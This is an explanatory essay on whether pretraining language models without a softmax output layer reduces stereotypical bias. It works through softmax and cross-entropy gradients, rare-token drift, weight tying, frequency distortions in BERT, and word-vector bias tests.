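# Does replacing the softmax output layer in language-model pretraining reduce stereotypical bias?

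## How language models are trained to predict words, and what stereotypical bias means

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. Developers pretrain most language models by having them give a probability to every item in a large vocabulary at each position, then raising the probability of the item that actually occurred. The softmax output layer produces those probabilities. In *Headless Language Models*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2023) pretrained models without this layer and measured a slightly lower score on the stereotype benchmark CrowS-Pairs (56.0% against 57.3%). They suggested that alternatives to the standard training loss "could mitigate some of the biases" that language models show. Whether replacing the layer reduces stereotyping depends on what the layer does during training and on what counts as a stereotype.

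### Tokens, embeddings and two kinds of model

Models handle text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. English tokens mostly match whole words, while words in other languages break into smaller pieces. For example, Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in the twelve-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy. The vocabulary, which is the list of all tokens, stays fixed during training. BERT, an early and widely used English model, has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, and the multilingual XLM-RoBERTa has 250,000.

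For each token, the model stores a vector of numbers called its embedding. The embeddings form the rows of a matrix $E$ with $d$ columns ($d$ is 768 in BERT). To process a text, the model looks up each token's embedding and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, which mix information between positions. The output at each position is another vector, $h$, which encodes the context there.

Left-to-right models, such as GPT, compute $h$ from the preceding tokens only and predict the next one. Jurafsky and Martin describe them as the most common language models in use today. Multiplying the probabilities they assign to the actual tokens in a sentence gives the probability of the whole sentence. Masked models, such as BERT, fill in blanks using the words on both sides. BERT's training procedure selected 15% of the tokens in each text, replaced 80% of those with a mask symbol, swapped 10%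 for random tokens and left 10% unchanged. The model then had to predict the original tokens. Masked models are mostly used for tasks such as classification. They do not directly give the probability of a sentence, because each prediction already uses the words that follow.

Both types normally end in the same output layer and learn from the same loss. Godey and colleagues trained headless versions of both, but they report stereotype scores only for left-to-right models.

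### Softmax, cross-entropy and what one training step does

The output layer is a matrix with one row, $v_k$, for each token $k$ in the vocabulary. The score of token $k$ is the dot product of its row with the context vector, $u_k = v_k \cdot h$, which is large when the two vectors point the same way. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of these powers over the whole vocabulary.

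$$p_k = \frac{e^{u_k}}{\sum_{j \in V} e^{u_j}}$$

Every token's score appears in the denominator, so no token's probability can rise without others falling.

Cross-entropy, the standard loss, is minus the log of the probability that the model gave to the token that occurred. Writing $o$ for that token,

$$L = -\log p_o .$$

The loss is zero if the model gives the right token a probability of one, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Training minimises the average loss over every position in a left-to-right model, and over the selected 15% of positions in a masked model like BERT.

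Perplexity is the same quantity in more readable units, $e$ raised to the average loss on a test text:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(w_i \mid \text{context})\right)$$

Here $w_i$ is the $i$-th of the $n$ tokens. A model that spreads its probability evenly over four tokens has a perplexity of 4, and a better model has a lower perplexity. Because perplexity depends on how the text divides into tokens, comparisons are safest between models that share a vocabulary.

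Jurafsky and Martin illustrate softmax with a four-word vocabulary, which makes a training step easy to follow. The context is "So long and thanks for", and the right next word is "all". The exponentials of the four scores below are 3.32, 2.46, 1.11 and 0.61, which sum to 7.49. Dividing each exponential by that sum gives the probabilities. The probability of "all" is 0.443, so the loss is $-\log 0.443$, or 0.81, using the natural log.

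| Token | Score | Probability | Gradient on score | Score after one step | Probability after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all (right) | 1.2 | 0.443 | −0.557 | 1.757 | 0.638 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.328 | 0.328 | 0.572 | 0.195 |
| your | 0.1 | 0.148 | 0.148 | −0.048 | 0.105 |
| that | −0.5 | 0.081 | 0.081 | −0.581 | 0.062 |

The gradient column gives the rate at which the loss changes with each score. For the right token it is the predicted probability minus 1; for every other token it is simply the predicted probability. Press and Wolf (2016), in *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models*, write out what follows for the output vectors themselves:

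$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_k} = \begin{cases} (p_k - 1)\,h & \text{if } k \text{ is the right token} \\ p_k\,h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Training moves each vector against its gradient. The vector for "all" therefore moves towards the context vector $h$, and the other three move away from it, each in proportion to its word's probability before the step. The sizes of these three movements add up to the size of the movement towards $h$, because the probabilities sum to one. The last two columns of the table show the result of one step when the step size is 1, the context vector has length 1 and only the output vectors are updated. The loss falls from 0.81 to 0.45.

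The step moved the vector for "that" away from the context even though "that" was already the least likely word. Softmax never gives a probability of exactly zero, so this happens to every wrong token at every position. With a vocabulary of 50,000, each prediction moves one vector towards the context and 49,999 away from it.

Most of those 49,999 tokens are rare, because a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank in the frequency table (Zipf's law). A token might occur only once in a million positions. At the start of training, the model spreads its probability almost evenly, so this token gets about 1/50,000 at each position. If that stayed constant over a million positions, the pushes would add up to about 20, against a single pull of about 1. The imbalance lasts until the token's average probability has dropped to roughly its true frequency. The pull reflects the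 one context in which the token occurred, but the early pushes point away from whatever contexts the corpus contains, so they depend on the token's rarity and hardly at all on its meaning.

### Weight tying

The input embeddings and the output layer are matrices of the same size, each with one row per token. Weight tying uses a single matrix for both, so that $v_k = e_k$, where $e_k$ is the embedding of token $k$. This makes the model smaller. Press and Wolf used it to cut a model from 66 million parameters to 51 million, and the model's perplexity on a standard test text improved from 78.4 to 74.3.

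Tying the input and output embeddings also changes which vectors each training step updates. In an untied model, a token's input embedding changes only when that token appears in the input, so rare words get few updates. Tying makes every row of the shared matrix an output vector as well, so every row changes at every step. Press and Wolf concluded that a tied matrix should end up more like an output layer than a set of input embeddings.

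More recent work on larger models supports this. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, compared two training runs of the one-billion-parameter model OLMo-1B, one tied and one untied. After they fitted a linear map between the matrices, the tied matrix had an average cosine similarity of 0.719 with the untied output layer and 0.525 with the untied input embeddings. The two runs used different versions of the training data, which may explain part of the difference. They also found that the output layer's gradients dominate the shared matrix early in training, and that scaling up the input gradients weakens the effect. These gradient results are better evidence for the mechanism.

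*Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama-3.2, Gemma-3 and SmolLM2 among the small and medium models that tie their weights, and DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-2 among the larger ones that do not. In an untied model, the pushes act directly on the output vectors and reach the input embeddings only indirectly, through the layers in between. This matters for the headless result because Godey and colleagues took the architecture for their left-to-right models from Pythia, a family of openly released models that, according to Lopardo and colleagues, leaves its embeddings untied at every size. If the conventional model in the stereotype comparison kept that setting, an argument about how softmax distorts *tied* embeddings does not straightforwardly apply to it.

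### Contrastive learning

Contrastive learning replaces the full vocabulary with a short list. For each training example there is a small set of candidates $C$, containing one right item and some wrong ones (the "negatives"), and the model has to score the right one highest. A common form of the loss is

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{h \cdot c^{+}}}{\sum_{c \in C} e^{h \cdot c}}$$

where $c^{+}$ is the vector of the right candidate. The items need not be words. Researchers have used losses of this kind to pretrain models of images and speech, and to train models that represent whole sentences.

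The formula is still a softmax, but the denominator sums over a different set of items. Suppose the only candidates in the four-word example are "all" and "your". Their scores of 1.2 and 0.1 give probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, and the loss is 0.29. The step pulls "all" towards the context with a weight of 0.25 and pushes "your" away with the same weight. This loss does not move the output vectors of "the" and "that", because they are not candidates.

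How often a token gets pushed therefore depends on how often it turns up as a wrong candidate, or negative. If negatives are drawn evenly from the vocabulary, rare tokens turn up as often as common ones. The headless model takes its negatives from running text, so common tokens turn up far more often.

Earlier methods also shortened the list. The conference version of Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) cites some that estimate the softmax denominator from a subset of the vocabulary, in order to approximate the usual probabilities with fewer computing resources. A headless model, by contrast, is not trained to predict those probabilities during pretraining, and it needs some further training with an ordinary output layer to generate text well.

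### What counts as stereotypical bias

Stereotypical bias here means a model's systematic preference for associating a social group with a stereotyped trait. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of "The professor said that" followed by "he". A model trained on enough sentences like this might learn to associate professors only with male pronouns.

A stereotypical association differs from plain word frequency. A change in the ratio between the probabilities of "he" and "she" when "professor" replaces "person" would be evidence of a stereotype about professors. Suppose a model gives "he" a probability of 0.30 and "she" 0.10 after "The professor said that". If the model also prefers "he" by three to one after "The person said that", the word "professor" has not affected the ratio, which reflects a general tilt towards "he". Such a tilt may be objectionable too, but it is a different fault, and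 a different remedy might fix it.

Unequal quality of representation is different from stereotypical bias. A model may handle language from or about one group less accurately than language from or about another, for instance because the first group's names or dialect appear less often in its training text. In lecture slides, the linguist Emily Bender lists this as "quality of service" and gives the example of speech recognition that works better for some groups. A model can have this fault without reproducing any particular stereotype. For example, it may have a poor vector for a rare surname. A better vector for that surname could let the model reproduce more faithfully how the training text describes people with that name, including any stereotypes.

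Both of these are properties of a model, whereas harms happen to people. Representational harm occurs when a system portrays a social group unfavourably or demeans it, as when a chatbot produces a degrading stereotype. Allocative harm occurs when a system distributes resources or opportunities unfairly, as when a screening tool rejects qualified applicants from one group. Authors draw the boundaries differently. Columbia University's *Bias, Fairness, and Privacy*, a set of course notes, classes differences in performance as allocative harm, whereas Bender puts them in a separate category and adds that the categories overlap.

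The softmax mechanism and the headless result concern different things. The gradient arithmetic concerns how often a token occurs, so it bears most directly on the quality of rare tokens' vectors, including those for the names of less-mentioned groups. CrowS-Pairs tests association by comparing the probabilities of more and less stereotypical sentences. Linking the two requires a further claim, that poor vectors for rare words make a model's associations more stereotypical. Neither the mechanism nor the benchmark involves decisions about jobs or loans, so a drop in the CrowS-Pairs score from 57.3% to 56.0%, even if real, would not by itself show any reduction in allocative harm.

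## The view that predicting over the whole vocabulary is a source of bias

Godey and colleagues explain only briefly why headless training might reduce bias, and they lean on earlier papers for the details. Their argument has four parts:

1. Cross-entropy pushes the vectors of rare and unused tokens in a shared direction. There is a proof of this, under simplifying conditions.
2. Trained models represent rare words differently from common ones. There are measurements of this in BERT.
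3. The differences fall on social groups, because text mentions some groups far less than others. There are measurements of this too, for country names.
4. Changing the objective would therefore reduce bias. This is an inference.

The first three claims each have decent evidence, but the connections between them are weaker. The proof is about the vectors in the output layer, while the measurements were made on the vectors that BERT computes for words in context. Every model measured was also trained with cross-entropy, so the measurements cannot show what a different loss would do.

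### Why rare tokens drift in the same direction

The proof comes from Gao, He and colleagues (2019), in *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*. They started by plotting the word vectors of an English-to-German translation model with tied embeddings. In the two-dimensional plot, the vectors lay in a narrow cone on one side of the origin, and almost every pair had a positive cosine similarity. Vectors from Word2Vec, an older method of learning word vectors, spread out around the origin, as did the output vectors of a small network that classifies handwritten digits.

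The digit classifier also ends in a softmax, so a softmax alone does not produce a cone. But the classifier has only ten classes, each correct about a tenth of the time, whereas more than 90% of the vocabulary in the translation data had frequencies below one in a thousand. Gao and colleagues argue that this rarity explains the difference, since a rare token is a wrong answer at almost every position, and training pushes it away from the context vector each time.

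To see where the pushes lead, they first take a token that never occurs in the training text and hold everything else in the model fixed. The token's vector $w$ then affects the loss only through the softmax denominator, so training minimises

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\log\left(e^{h_i\cdot w}+C_i\right)$$

where $h_i$ is the context vector at position $i$ and $C_i$ is the sum of the other tokens' exponentials there. Each term shrinks as $h_i \cdot w$ falls. Suppose some direction has a negative dot product with every context vector. Moving $w$ in that direction lowers every term, and goes on lowering them however far $w$ travels. The loss has no finite minimum, and the best vector is infinitely long.

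A direction that points away from every context vector exists exactly when the convex hull of the context vectors (the smallest convex region that contains them all) does not include the origin. For example, the direction (−1, 0) points away from both (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5). If the text also produces the context vector (−1, 0), the three vectors form a triangle around the origin. No direction then points away from all three, because any direction that points away from the first two vectors must point towards the third.

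Whether a real model resembles the two-vector case depends on layer normalisation, a step that many models apply just before the output layer. It subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each coordinate by a learned number $g_k$ and adds another learned number $b_k$. After the subtraction the coordinates sum to zero, so every context vector that comes out of this step satisfies

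$$\sum_k \frac{h_k}{g_k} = \sum_k \frac{b_k}{g_k}.$$

The right-hand side is the same for every context. Unless this sum is exactly zero, all the context vectors lie on one plane that misses the origin, so a single direction points away from all of them. Ordinary training does not force the sum to be zero, and Gao and colleagues report that they also checked the condition empirically. Llama and many other recent models use a simpler normalisation without the subtraction or the added numbers, so this algebra does not cover them.

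Most tokens do occur sometimes. For these, Gao and colleagues split the text into sentences without the token, which contribute a loss $L_A$, and the fraction $\varepsilon$ of sentences with it, which contribute $L_B$. They then bound the distance between the best vector for the whole text, $w^*_\varepsilon$, and the best vector for the sentences without the token, $w^*$:

$$\lVert w^* - w^*_\varepsilon \rVert^2 \le \frac{4\varepsilon B}{\alpha - \varepsilon(\alpha+\beta)}$$

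Here $\alpha$ is the least curvature of $L_A$, $\beta$ limits how much $L_B$ can curve the other way, and $B$ limits the size of $L_B$. With made-up values of $\alpha = 0.01$, $\beta = 1$ and $B = 10$, a token that appears in 1 in 10,000 sentences must end up within 0.64 of the position it would take if it never appeared. For a token in 1 in a million sentences, the distance is at most 0.06. Two rare tokens are absent from nearly the same sentences, so they should end up near each other.

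The bound requires $L_A$ to have some curvature in every direction. The loss is almost flat for a token with a tiny probability, so in practice most of the curvature would have to come from an added penalty on long vectors. A bigger limitation is that the proofs hold the rest of the model fixed, while in real training the context vectors and the other tokens' vectors also change. The theorems therefore explain the cone well, but they do not prove that ordinary training must produce one.

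Gao and colleagues also tried a remedy that kept cross-entropy and added a penalty on the average cosine similarity between word vectors. The vectors spread out around the origin, the English-to-German BLEU score rose from 27.3 to 28.4, and the perplexity of a separate language model fell from 52.0 to 50.0 in its best configuration. This partly supports the argument about bias, because it shows that changing the loss can change the geometry while the data stay the same. But it also suggests that someone worried about the cone could keep the softmax layer and add a penalty. Gao and colleagues did not measure social bias with or without the penalty.

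Godey and colleagues cite two later papers for the general claim that skewed token frequencies can harm representations: *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens* by Yu and colleagues (2022) and *Outlier Dimensions That Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* by Puccetti and colleagues (2022).

More recent evidence suggests that the effect depends on weight tying. Lopardo and colleagues plotted the length of each token's vector against the token's frequency in OLMo-1B after 10,000 training steps. In the untied model's output layer and the tied model's shared matrix, vectors got longer with frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences, then shorter again. The untied model's input embeddings showed almost none of this pattern, and their lengths had barely changed from their starting values. This fits the fact that output gradients made up about 70% of the total in tied models during the first 1,000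 steps. Lopardo and colleagues also cite Machina and Mercer (2024), who found that the untied Pythia models spread their representations more evenly than tied models do.

These findings support the idea that word frequency has its effect in the output layer. They also suggest that untied input embeddings are largely unaffected, at least early in training, which weakens the argument as it applies to untied models such as Pythia. The "bias" in the title of the weight-tying paper is a pull towards the output layer's role, and Lopardo and colleagues did not measure social bias.

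### How BERT represents common and rare words

The evidence that word frequency affects a trained model's representations comes mainly from *Frequency-based Distortions in Contextualized Word Embeddings* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2021). BERT's vector for a word depends on the surrounding words, so each word has a cloud of vectors, one for each appearance. Zhou and colleagues took these vectors from BERT's last four layers and compared the clouds of common and rare words.

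Their "identity probe" tests how easily a simple classifier can tell which word a vector came from. They sampled 24,000 words, divided them into 24 groups of 1,000, and trained a classifier for each group on one example of each word. They then tested the classifiers on ten more examples per word. The classifiers were wrong 40% of the time for words that occur over 10 million times in BERT's training data, but only 3% of the time for words that occur between 100 and 1,000 times.

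Multiple meanings probably explain part of the gap. Common words tend to have more senses, and the error rate was 34% for words with more than ten dictionary senses, compared with 4% for words with one.

They also measured the size of the clouds for 500 words by taking ten vectors per word and finding the smallest sphere that contained each word's vectors. More common words tended to have larger clouds. The radius had a correlation of 0.63 with the log of the word's frequency, so frequency accounts for about 40% of the variation in radius.

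The size of the clouds has some effect on how similar two words appear. Zhou and colleagues compared BERT's cosine similarities with human ratings on a scale from 0 to 10. BERT's similarities tended to be too high where the clouds were small and too low where they were large. From BERT's vectors, Zhou and colleagues predicted a rating of 5.8 for "alcohol" and "chemistry", which have small clouds, and 0.76 for "eliminate" and "out", which have large ones. People rated the pairs 3.6 and 4.4. The correlation between cloud size and the error ranged from 0.24 to 0.42, depending on how similar the words were. The error's correlation with word frequency itself was weak, at 0.10 to 0.20.

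These results do not confirm the drift that Gao and colleagues describe. Rare words were the easiest for a classifier to identify, whereas one might expect it to confuse them if rare tokens simply bunched together. Both findings can be true, because vectors can share a large common component and still differ enough for a classifier to separate them, and the layers between the embeddings and the output may undo some of the bunching. But neither team tested whether drift in the output layer causes the small clouds further down, and the argument about bias depends on something like this being true.

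### Country names

Zhou and colleagues then looked at whether the differences have a social pattern. There is one in BERT's vocabulary, which includes the names of 46 of the 67 British cities with more than 100,000 people, but only 2 of the 92 Nigerian ones. Country names also differ in the size of their clouds. The table gives the average cloud radius for each region as a percentage of the North American average.

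| Region | BERT, ordinary sentences | BERT, identical sentences | Multilingual BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Europe | 92 | 89 | 89 |
| Middle East | 92 | 92 | 88 |
| Asia | 91 | 89 | 88 |
| South America | 89 | 88 | 91 |
| Oceania | 87 | 88 | 81 |
| Central America and Caribbean | 85 | 87 | 83 |
| Africa | 85 | 87 | 83 |

Radius had a real correlation of 0.36 with the log of a country's gross domestic product, but this leaves about 87% of the variation unexplained. Much of the regional contrast also comes from North America, which contains very few countries when Central America and the Caribbean are grouped separately. In ordinary sentences, the averages for the other regions are all between 85% and 92%.

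The names of countries with small clouds are also more similar to one another. Zhou and colleagues counted how many other country names had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with each name. The United States had 1, Canada 6, France 12, Uganda 30 and Algeria 37. Venezuela had the most of the twelve countries listed, whether its count is the 59 given in the text or the 51 in the table. On average, North American names had 5 and South American names had 31. The pattern has exceptions, though, and Spain had 25, more than Peru's 23.

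Zhou and colleagues tested whether the gaps arose because the test sentences about richer countries were more varied. They put every country name into the same sentences, such as one about wanting to visit a country and try its food. The gaps shrank slightly for Africa and Central America but mostly remained, so they reflect something BERT learned and not only the choice of test sentences.

A follow-up experiment placed 500 random words into 30 fixed sentences and trained a classifier to identify the sentence from the word's vector alone. The classifier failed 4.5% of the time for words that occurred fewer than 1,000 times in the training data, and less than 0.07% of the time for words that occurred more than 100,000 times. The vectors of common words carry more information about their surroundings, which may make their clouds larger even when the surroundings are the same for every word.

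More training data did not close the gaps. Multilingual BERT, which was also trained on Wikipedia articles in 104 other languages, had a slightly smaller gap for South America and a slightly larger one for Africa.

Zhou and colleagues compare the result to the well-known criticism that Western journalism treats Africa as homogeneous. This comparison best connects word frequency to stereotyping, since treating the members of a group as interchangeable is arguably a stereotype in itself.

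### From distorted vectors to a new objective

Godey and colleagues make the final inference, that alternatives to cross-entropy could reduce bias, in the ethics statement of the conference version. They cite Zhou and colleagues and "reasons evoked in Section 6". Section 6 is about vocabulary size, batch size and variants of the loss, and the relevant argument is in Appendix A. There they cite the proof about rare tokens and point out that the contrastive loss moves a rare token's vector only when the token appears in the batch. They write that this "should result in more meaningful representations".

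They are suitably cautious and offer the idea as a hope for future work. They did not repeat the identity probe, the cloud measurements or the country comparison on a headless model, so it is unknown whether headless training shrinks any of the gaps Zhou and colleagues found.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the distortions to word frequency in the training data and do not blame the loss. The only part of training they varied was the data, by switching to multilingual BERT. They recommend that developers publish word frequencies, as they already do other limitations of their models. They also write that "There is no set of distortions that is ideal or perfect." In their view, even a corpus that mentioned every topic equally often would distort things, because it would make some relationships look the same when they differ in the world. If they are right, a new loss might replace one set of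 distortions with another.

A defender of the argument could reply that frequency and the loss are both causes, since the data determine how often a word appears and the loss determines how that frequency affects its vector. This seems right in principle. The cosine penalty that Gao and colleagues added is better evidence for it than anything in the BERT study, because the penalty changed the geometry while the data stayed fixed. But that experiment examined the layout of word vectors in a tied translation model, which is only distantly related to stereotypes.

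The more serious problem is that making countries look alike is a different fault from preferring a stereotype, and fixing one could make the other better or worse. Suppose the training text contains many descriptions of several African countries as poor but little about Uganda. A model that barely distinguishes Uganda from its neighbours will apply the description to Uganda as well, and a more distinct vector would reduce this stereotyping. But if the text contains a stereotype specifically about Ugandans, a more distinct vector would let the model learn it more accurately, while a less distinct one would weaken it. Which effect is larger depends on the text, so the geometry of the vectors is not enough to predict it.

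Many stereotypes are about groups with common names, such as "women", "black" and "old", and the proof about rare tokens barely applies to words this frequent. If the softmax layer contributes to stereotyping through rare tokens, removing it should reduce stereotyping mostly for groups that the training text seldom mentions, such as people from small countries, and much less for gender. Godey and colleagues report only one overall stereotype score for each model, so their results cannot show whether this happened.

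### Newer work on the output layer and word frequency

Since 2025, several researchers have studied the output layer or the effects of word frequency more directly. Most of this work does not address social bias, but it is relevant to whether the softmax layer damages what a model learns.

Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, argue that the output layer holds back training in general. The loss produces a gradient with one number for each token in the vocabulary, often over 100,000. The rest of the model receives this signal only through the output matrix, which compresses it to the width of the context vector, a few thousand numbers at most in their tests. Across GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3, they found that the part lost in compression had 95% to 99% of the length of the full gradient. Because the lost and surviving parts are at right angles, by Pythagoras'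 theorem the surviving part still has roughly 14% to 31% of the full length. This is consistent with the cosine similarities of about 0.1 to 0.3 that they report between the full gradient and the surviving part. The surviving part also gave relatively more weight to tokens that the model considered unlikely, mostly as noise.

Godey and Artzi tested whether the compression matters by training eight models with about two billion parameters each, varying how many independent directions the output layer could use. The model with 4,096 directions reached the 32-direction model's final loss about 16 times faster. They measured loss and performance on standard tasks, but not social bias.

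A narrower output layer also limits the predictions a model can make, so this experiment mixes two possible causes. *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?* (Murugan, 2026) separates them by leaving the output layer intact and restricting only the gradient passed back to the rest of the model. Halving the number of directions in that gradient raised the loss by 0.059, compared with 0.180 for halving the output layer itself. Murugan also points out that the lost part of the gradient still updates the output layer. Removing it from that update in a smaller model raised the loss by 0.63, so it was already useful for training.

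The two papers also disagree about a case that resembles the rare-token problem. Godey and Artzi trained models on an artificial language in which each sequence repeats one random token, and found that learning broke down as the vocabulary grew. They counted about 300 occurrences per token at the largest vocabulary size. Murugan notes that, with 64 repeats in each sequence, this is only about five independent examples per token. A shortage of examples could therefore explain the failure without any fault in the output layer. The same two explanations are in dispute for bias, since rare words and rarely mentioned groups also have few examples.

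Another of Murugan's tests bears directly on unused tokens. Raising the number of output classes from 256 to 4,096, with the new ones never correct, left the loss almost unchanged (2.259 against 2.264). Any drift in the vectors of the unused classes therefore did no measurable harm to prediction. Murugan's largest model had only 2.3 million parameters, almost 900 times fewer than Godey and Artzi's, so the results may not carry over to large models. Murugan did not measure social bias either.

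There is better evidence that cross-entropy training can leave a model poor at predicting rare words. Chung and Kim (2025), in *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training*, trained otherwise similar models with vocabularies from 24,000 to 196,000 tokens. With the largest vocabulary, the average loss on the 2,500 most common words fell by about 0.1, while the loss on the 20,000 rarest words rose from 11.2 to 13.4, which means the model typically gave a rare word about a ninth of its former probability. The overall loss still improved, from 3.179 to 3.136, because cross-entropy averages over occurrences and the common words make up about three quarters of the text.

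This trade-off could well mean that models work less well for people with uncommon names. But the runs varied the vocabulary and kept the loss function the same. Larger Pythia models improved on common words without getting worse on rare ones, so the trade-off is not inevitable under cross-entropy. Chung and Kim also report that constraining the lengths of the vectors, which erased the frequency signal, removed the benefit of the larger vocabulary. Some of what looks like distortion may therefore be useful information about word frequency. The experiments measured loss and task accuracy, but not social bias.

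Frequency effects also appear in models that no longer predict tokens. Developers use reward models to score a chatbot's possible answers, so that they can train it towards the answers people prefer. A reward model starts as an ordinary pretrained model but outputs a single score. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten reward models to score every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" More frequent words got higher scores in eight of the ten models for this question, in all ten for the question about the "best" thing, and in seven for the question about the "worst".

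Positive words are more common in English, which might explain some of this. After Christian and colleagues controlled for how positive each word was, the effect remained in five models for "greatest", two for "best" and eight for "worst". They suggest that a preference for common words carries over from pretraining. If so, replacing the output layer after pretraining is not enough to remove it. They had no reward models built on a different pretraining objective, so they could not tell whether the preference comes from the softmax layer or from the training text.

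Unlike the other recent studies here, this one found signs of social bias. Some of the reward models gave very low scores to words for minority groups, including "homosexuals", even though the question was positive. Christian and colleagues think this probably comes from the reward models' training examples, in which words for these groups appear disproportionately in answers that people rejected. They do not attribute it to word frequency.

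## The view that stereotypes come from the text, whatever the objective

The main alternative view is that stereotypes come from the training text rather than the output layer. In English text, "nurse" occurs near both "hospital" and "she" more often than chance would predict. A model needs associations like the first to predict words, and nothing in the training signal marks the second as a stereotype. On this view, any objective that teaches a model which words go together will also teach it stereotypes, so replacing the softmax layer should make little difference.

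For cross-entropy, a short calculation supports this. Suppose that after some context the text continues with token $k$ a fraction $q_k$ of the time. The average loss in that context is

$$-\sum_k q_k \log p_k,$$

which is smallest when $p_k = q_k$ for every token. If "she" follows "The nurse said that" eight times as often as "he" does, the best possible model makes "she" eight times as likely. An ideal cross-entropy model therefore copies the stereotypes in its text and adds none of its own. Real models have limited capacity and see most contexts only once, so the objective could still affect the errors they make. The calculation also covers only one loss, although the ideal scores under a contrastive loss depend on co-occurrence too.

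### Human biases in word vectors

The argument goes back to *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017). They studied GloVe, a method that gives each word a single vector based on how often it occurs near other words in a large collection of web pages. Their test adapts the Implicit Association Test from psychology, in which people respond faster when a task pairs two ideas that they already associate. For word vectors, cosine similarity takes the place of speed. Each word $w$ gets a score $s(w)$, which is its average similarity to a list of pleasant words minus its average similarity to a list of unpleasant ones. The effect size compares two groups of words, $X$ and $Y$:

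$$d = \frac{\text{mean}_{x \in X}\, s(x) - \text{mean}_{y \in Y}\, s(y)}{\text{standard deviation of } s \text{ over } X \cup Y}$$

Its largest possible value is 2. In an earlier draft of the paper, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) compared their results with those from the original psychology experiments.

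| More pleasant group | Less pleasant group | Effect size in people | Effect size in GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | Insects | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| Musical instruments | Weapons | 1.66 | 1.53 |
| European American names | African American names | 1.17 | 1.41 |

The two columns are not directly comparable, because the human results vary between people and the GloVe results vary between words, but the direction is the same in every row. The draft also covers names from a hiring experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers nearly 5,000 résumés that differed only in the applicant's name. Applicants with European American names were 50% more likely to get an interview. In GloVe, the European American names were also closer to the pleasant words, with an effect size of 1.50 or 1.28 depending on the word list.

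The flowers and insects matter to the argument because they show that GloVe learns a harmless association in the same way as a racist one. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues write that "bias is the regularities discovered". They define prejudice as the part of bias that has harmful consequences, and conclude that no algorithm can remove it without outside knowledge about society. Narayanan went further in *Language necessarily contains human biases*, a Princeton CITP blog post about the draft, writing that AI "will inevitably imbibe these biases". The paper's published title dropped "necessarily", which suits the evidence better, because the fact that a standard method picked up these biases does not mean every method must.

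GloVe has no softmax output layer. It adjusts the vectors until their dot products match the logs of the co-occurrence counts, without predicting a probability for each word in the vocabulary. So softmax is not needed for human-like bias. This is strong evidence against the view that softmax is the main source of bias, but weaker evidence against the milder claim that it makes bias somewhat worse. The tests also left out the rarest names, because some of the African American names occurred too seldom in the web text. The argument about rare tokens predicts the most distortion for those names.

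### Co-occurrence and stereotypes in language models

*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the argument on modern language models by measuring bias in more than 780 checkpoints, copies of a model saved at different points in training. The checkpoints came from OLMo 2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters, Pythia models, and a set of models trained on different text. The two benchmarks were a revised English version of CrowS-Pairs, with 1,677 sentence pairs, and StereoSet, with 2,106. A typical StereoSet item compares "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" with the same sentence about "diligent" people. Both benchmarks score the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns the stereotyped sentence a higher probability, after an adjustment for length.

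To compare these preferences with the training text, Yahia and colleagues used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance. For a shared word $u$ ("Italy") and a word $v$ that differs between the sentences ("lazy" or "diligent"), they calculated

$$\text{PMI}(u,v) = \log_2 M + \log_2\frac{n_{uv}+1}{(n_u+1)(n_v+1)}$$

where $n_u$ and $n_v$ are the number of times each word occurs, $n_{uv}$ is the number of times $u$ occurs with $v$ within 40 words of it, and $M$ is the total number of words. They then subtracted the PMI for the anti-stereotyped word $a$ from the PMI for the stereotyped word $s$. The terms for $M$ and $u$ cancel, which leaves

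$$\Delta_{\text{PMI}} = \log_2\frac{n_{us}+1}{n_{ua}+1} - \log_2\frac{n_s+1}{n_a+1}.$$

As a made-up example, suppose "Italy" occurs 80 times near "lazy" and 10 times near "diligent", with the ones included. The first term is $\log_2 8 = 3$. If "lazy" is twice as common as "diligent" overall, the second term is 1 and the gap is 2, so "Italy" goes with "lazy" four times as strongly as with "diligent", after allowing for how common the two words are.

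A model might still prefer a sentence just because its words are common or because it is short. Yahia and colleagues therefore calculated a partial correlation, in four steps:

1. They ranked the sentence pairs by PMI gap and by the model's bias score.
2. They also ranked the pairs on four control variables: the frequency of the shared words, the difference and the sum of the frequencies of the differing words, and the difference in sentence length.
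3. They used the control ranks to predict the PMI ranks and the bias ranks in two separate regressions.
4. They correlated what the two regressions left unexplained.

A positive result means that the model tends to prefer a stereotype more strongly when the text supports it more strongly, even after controlling for these measures of frequency and length.

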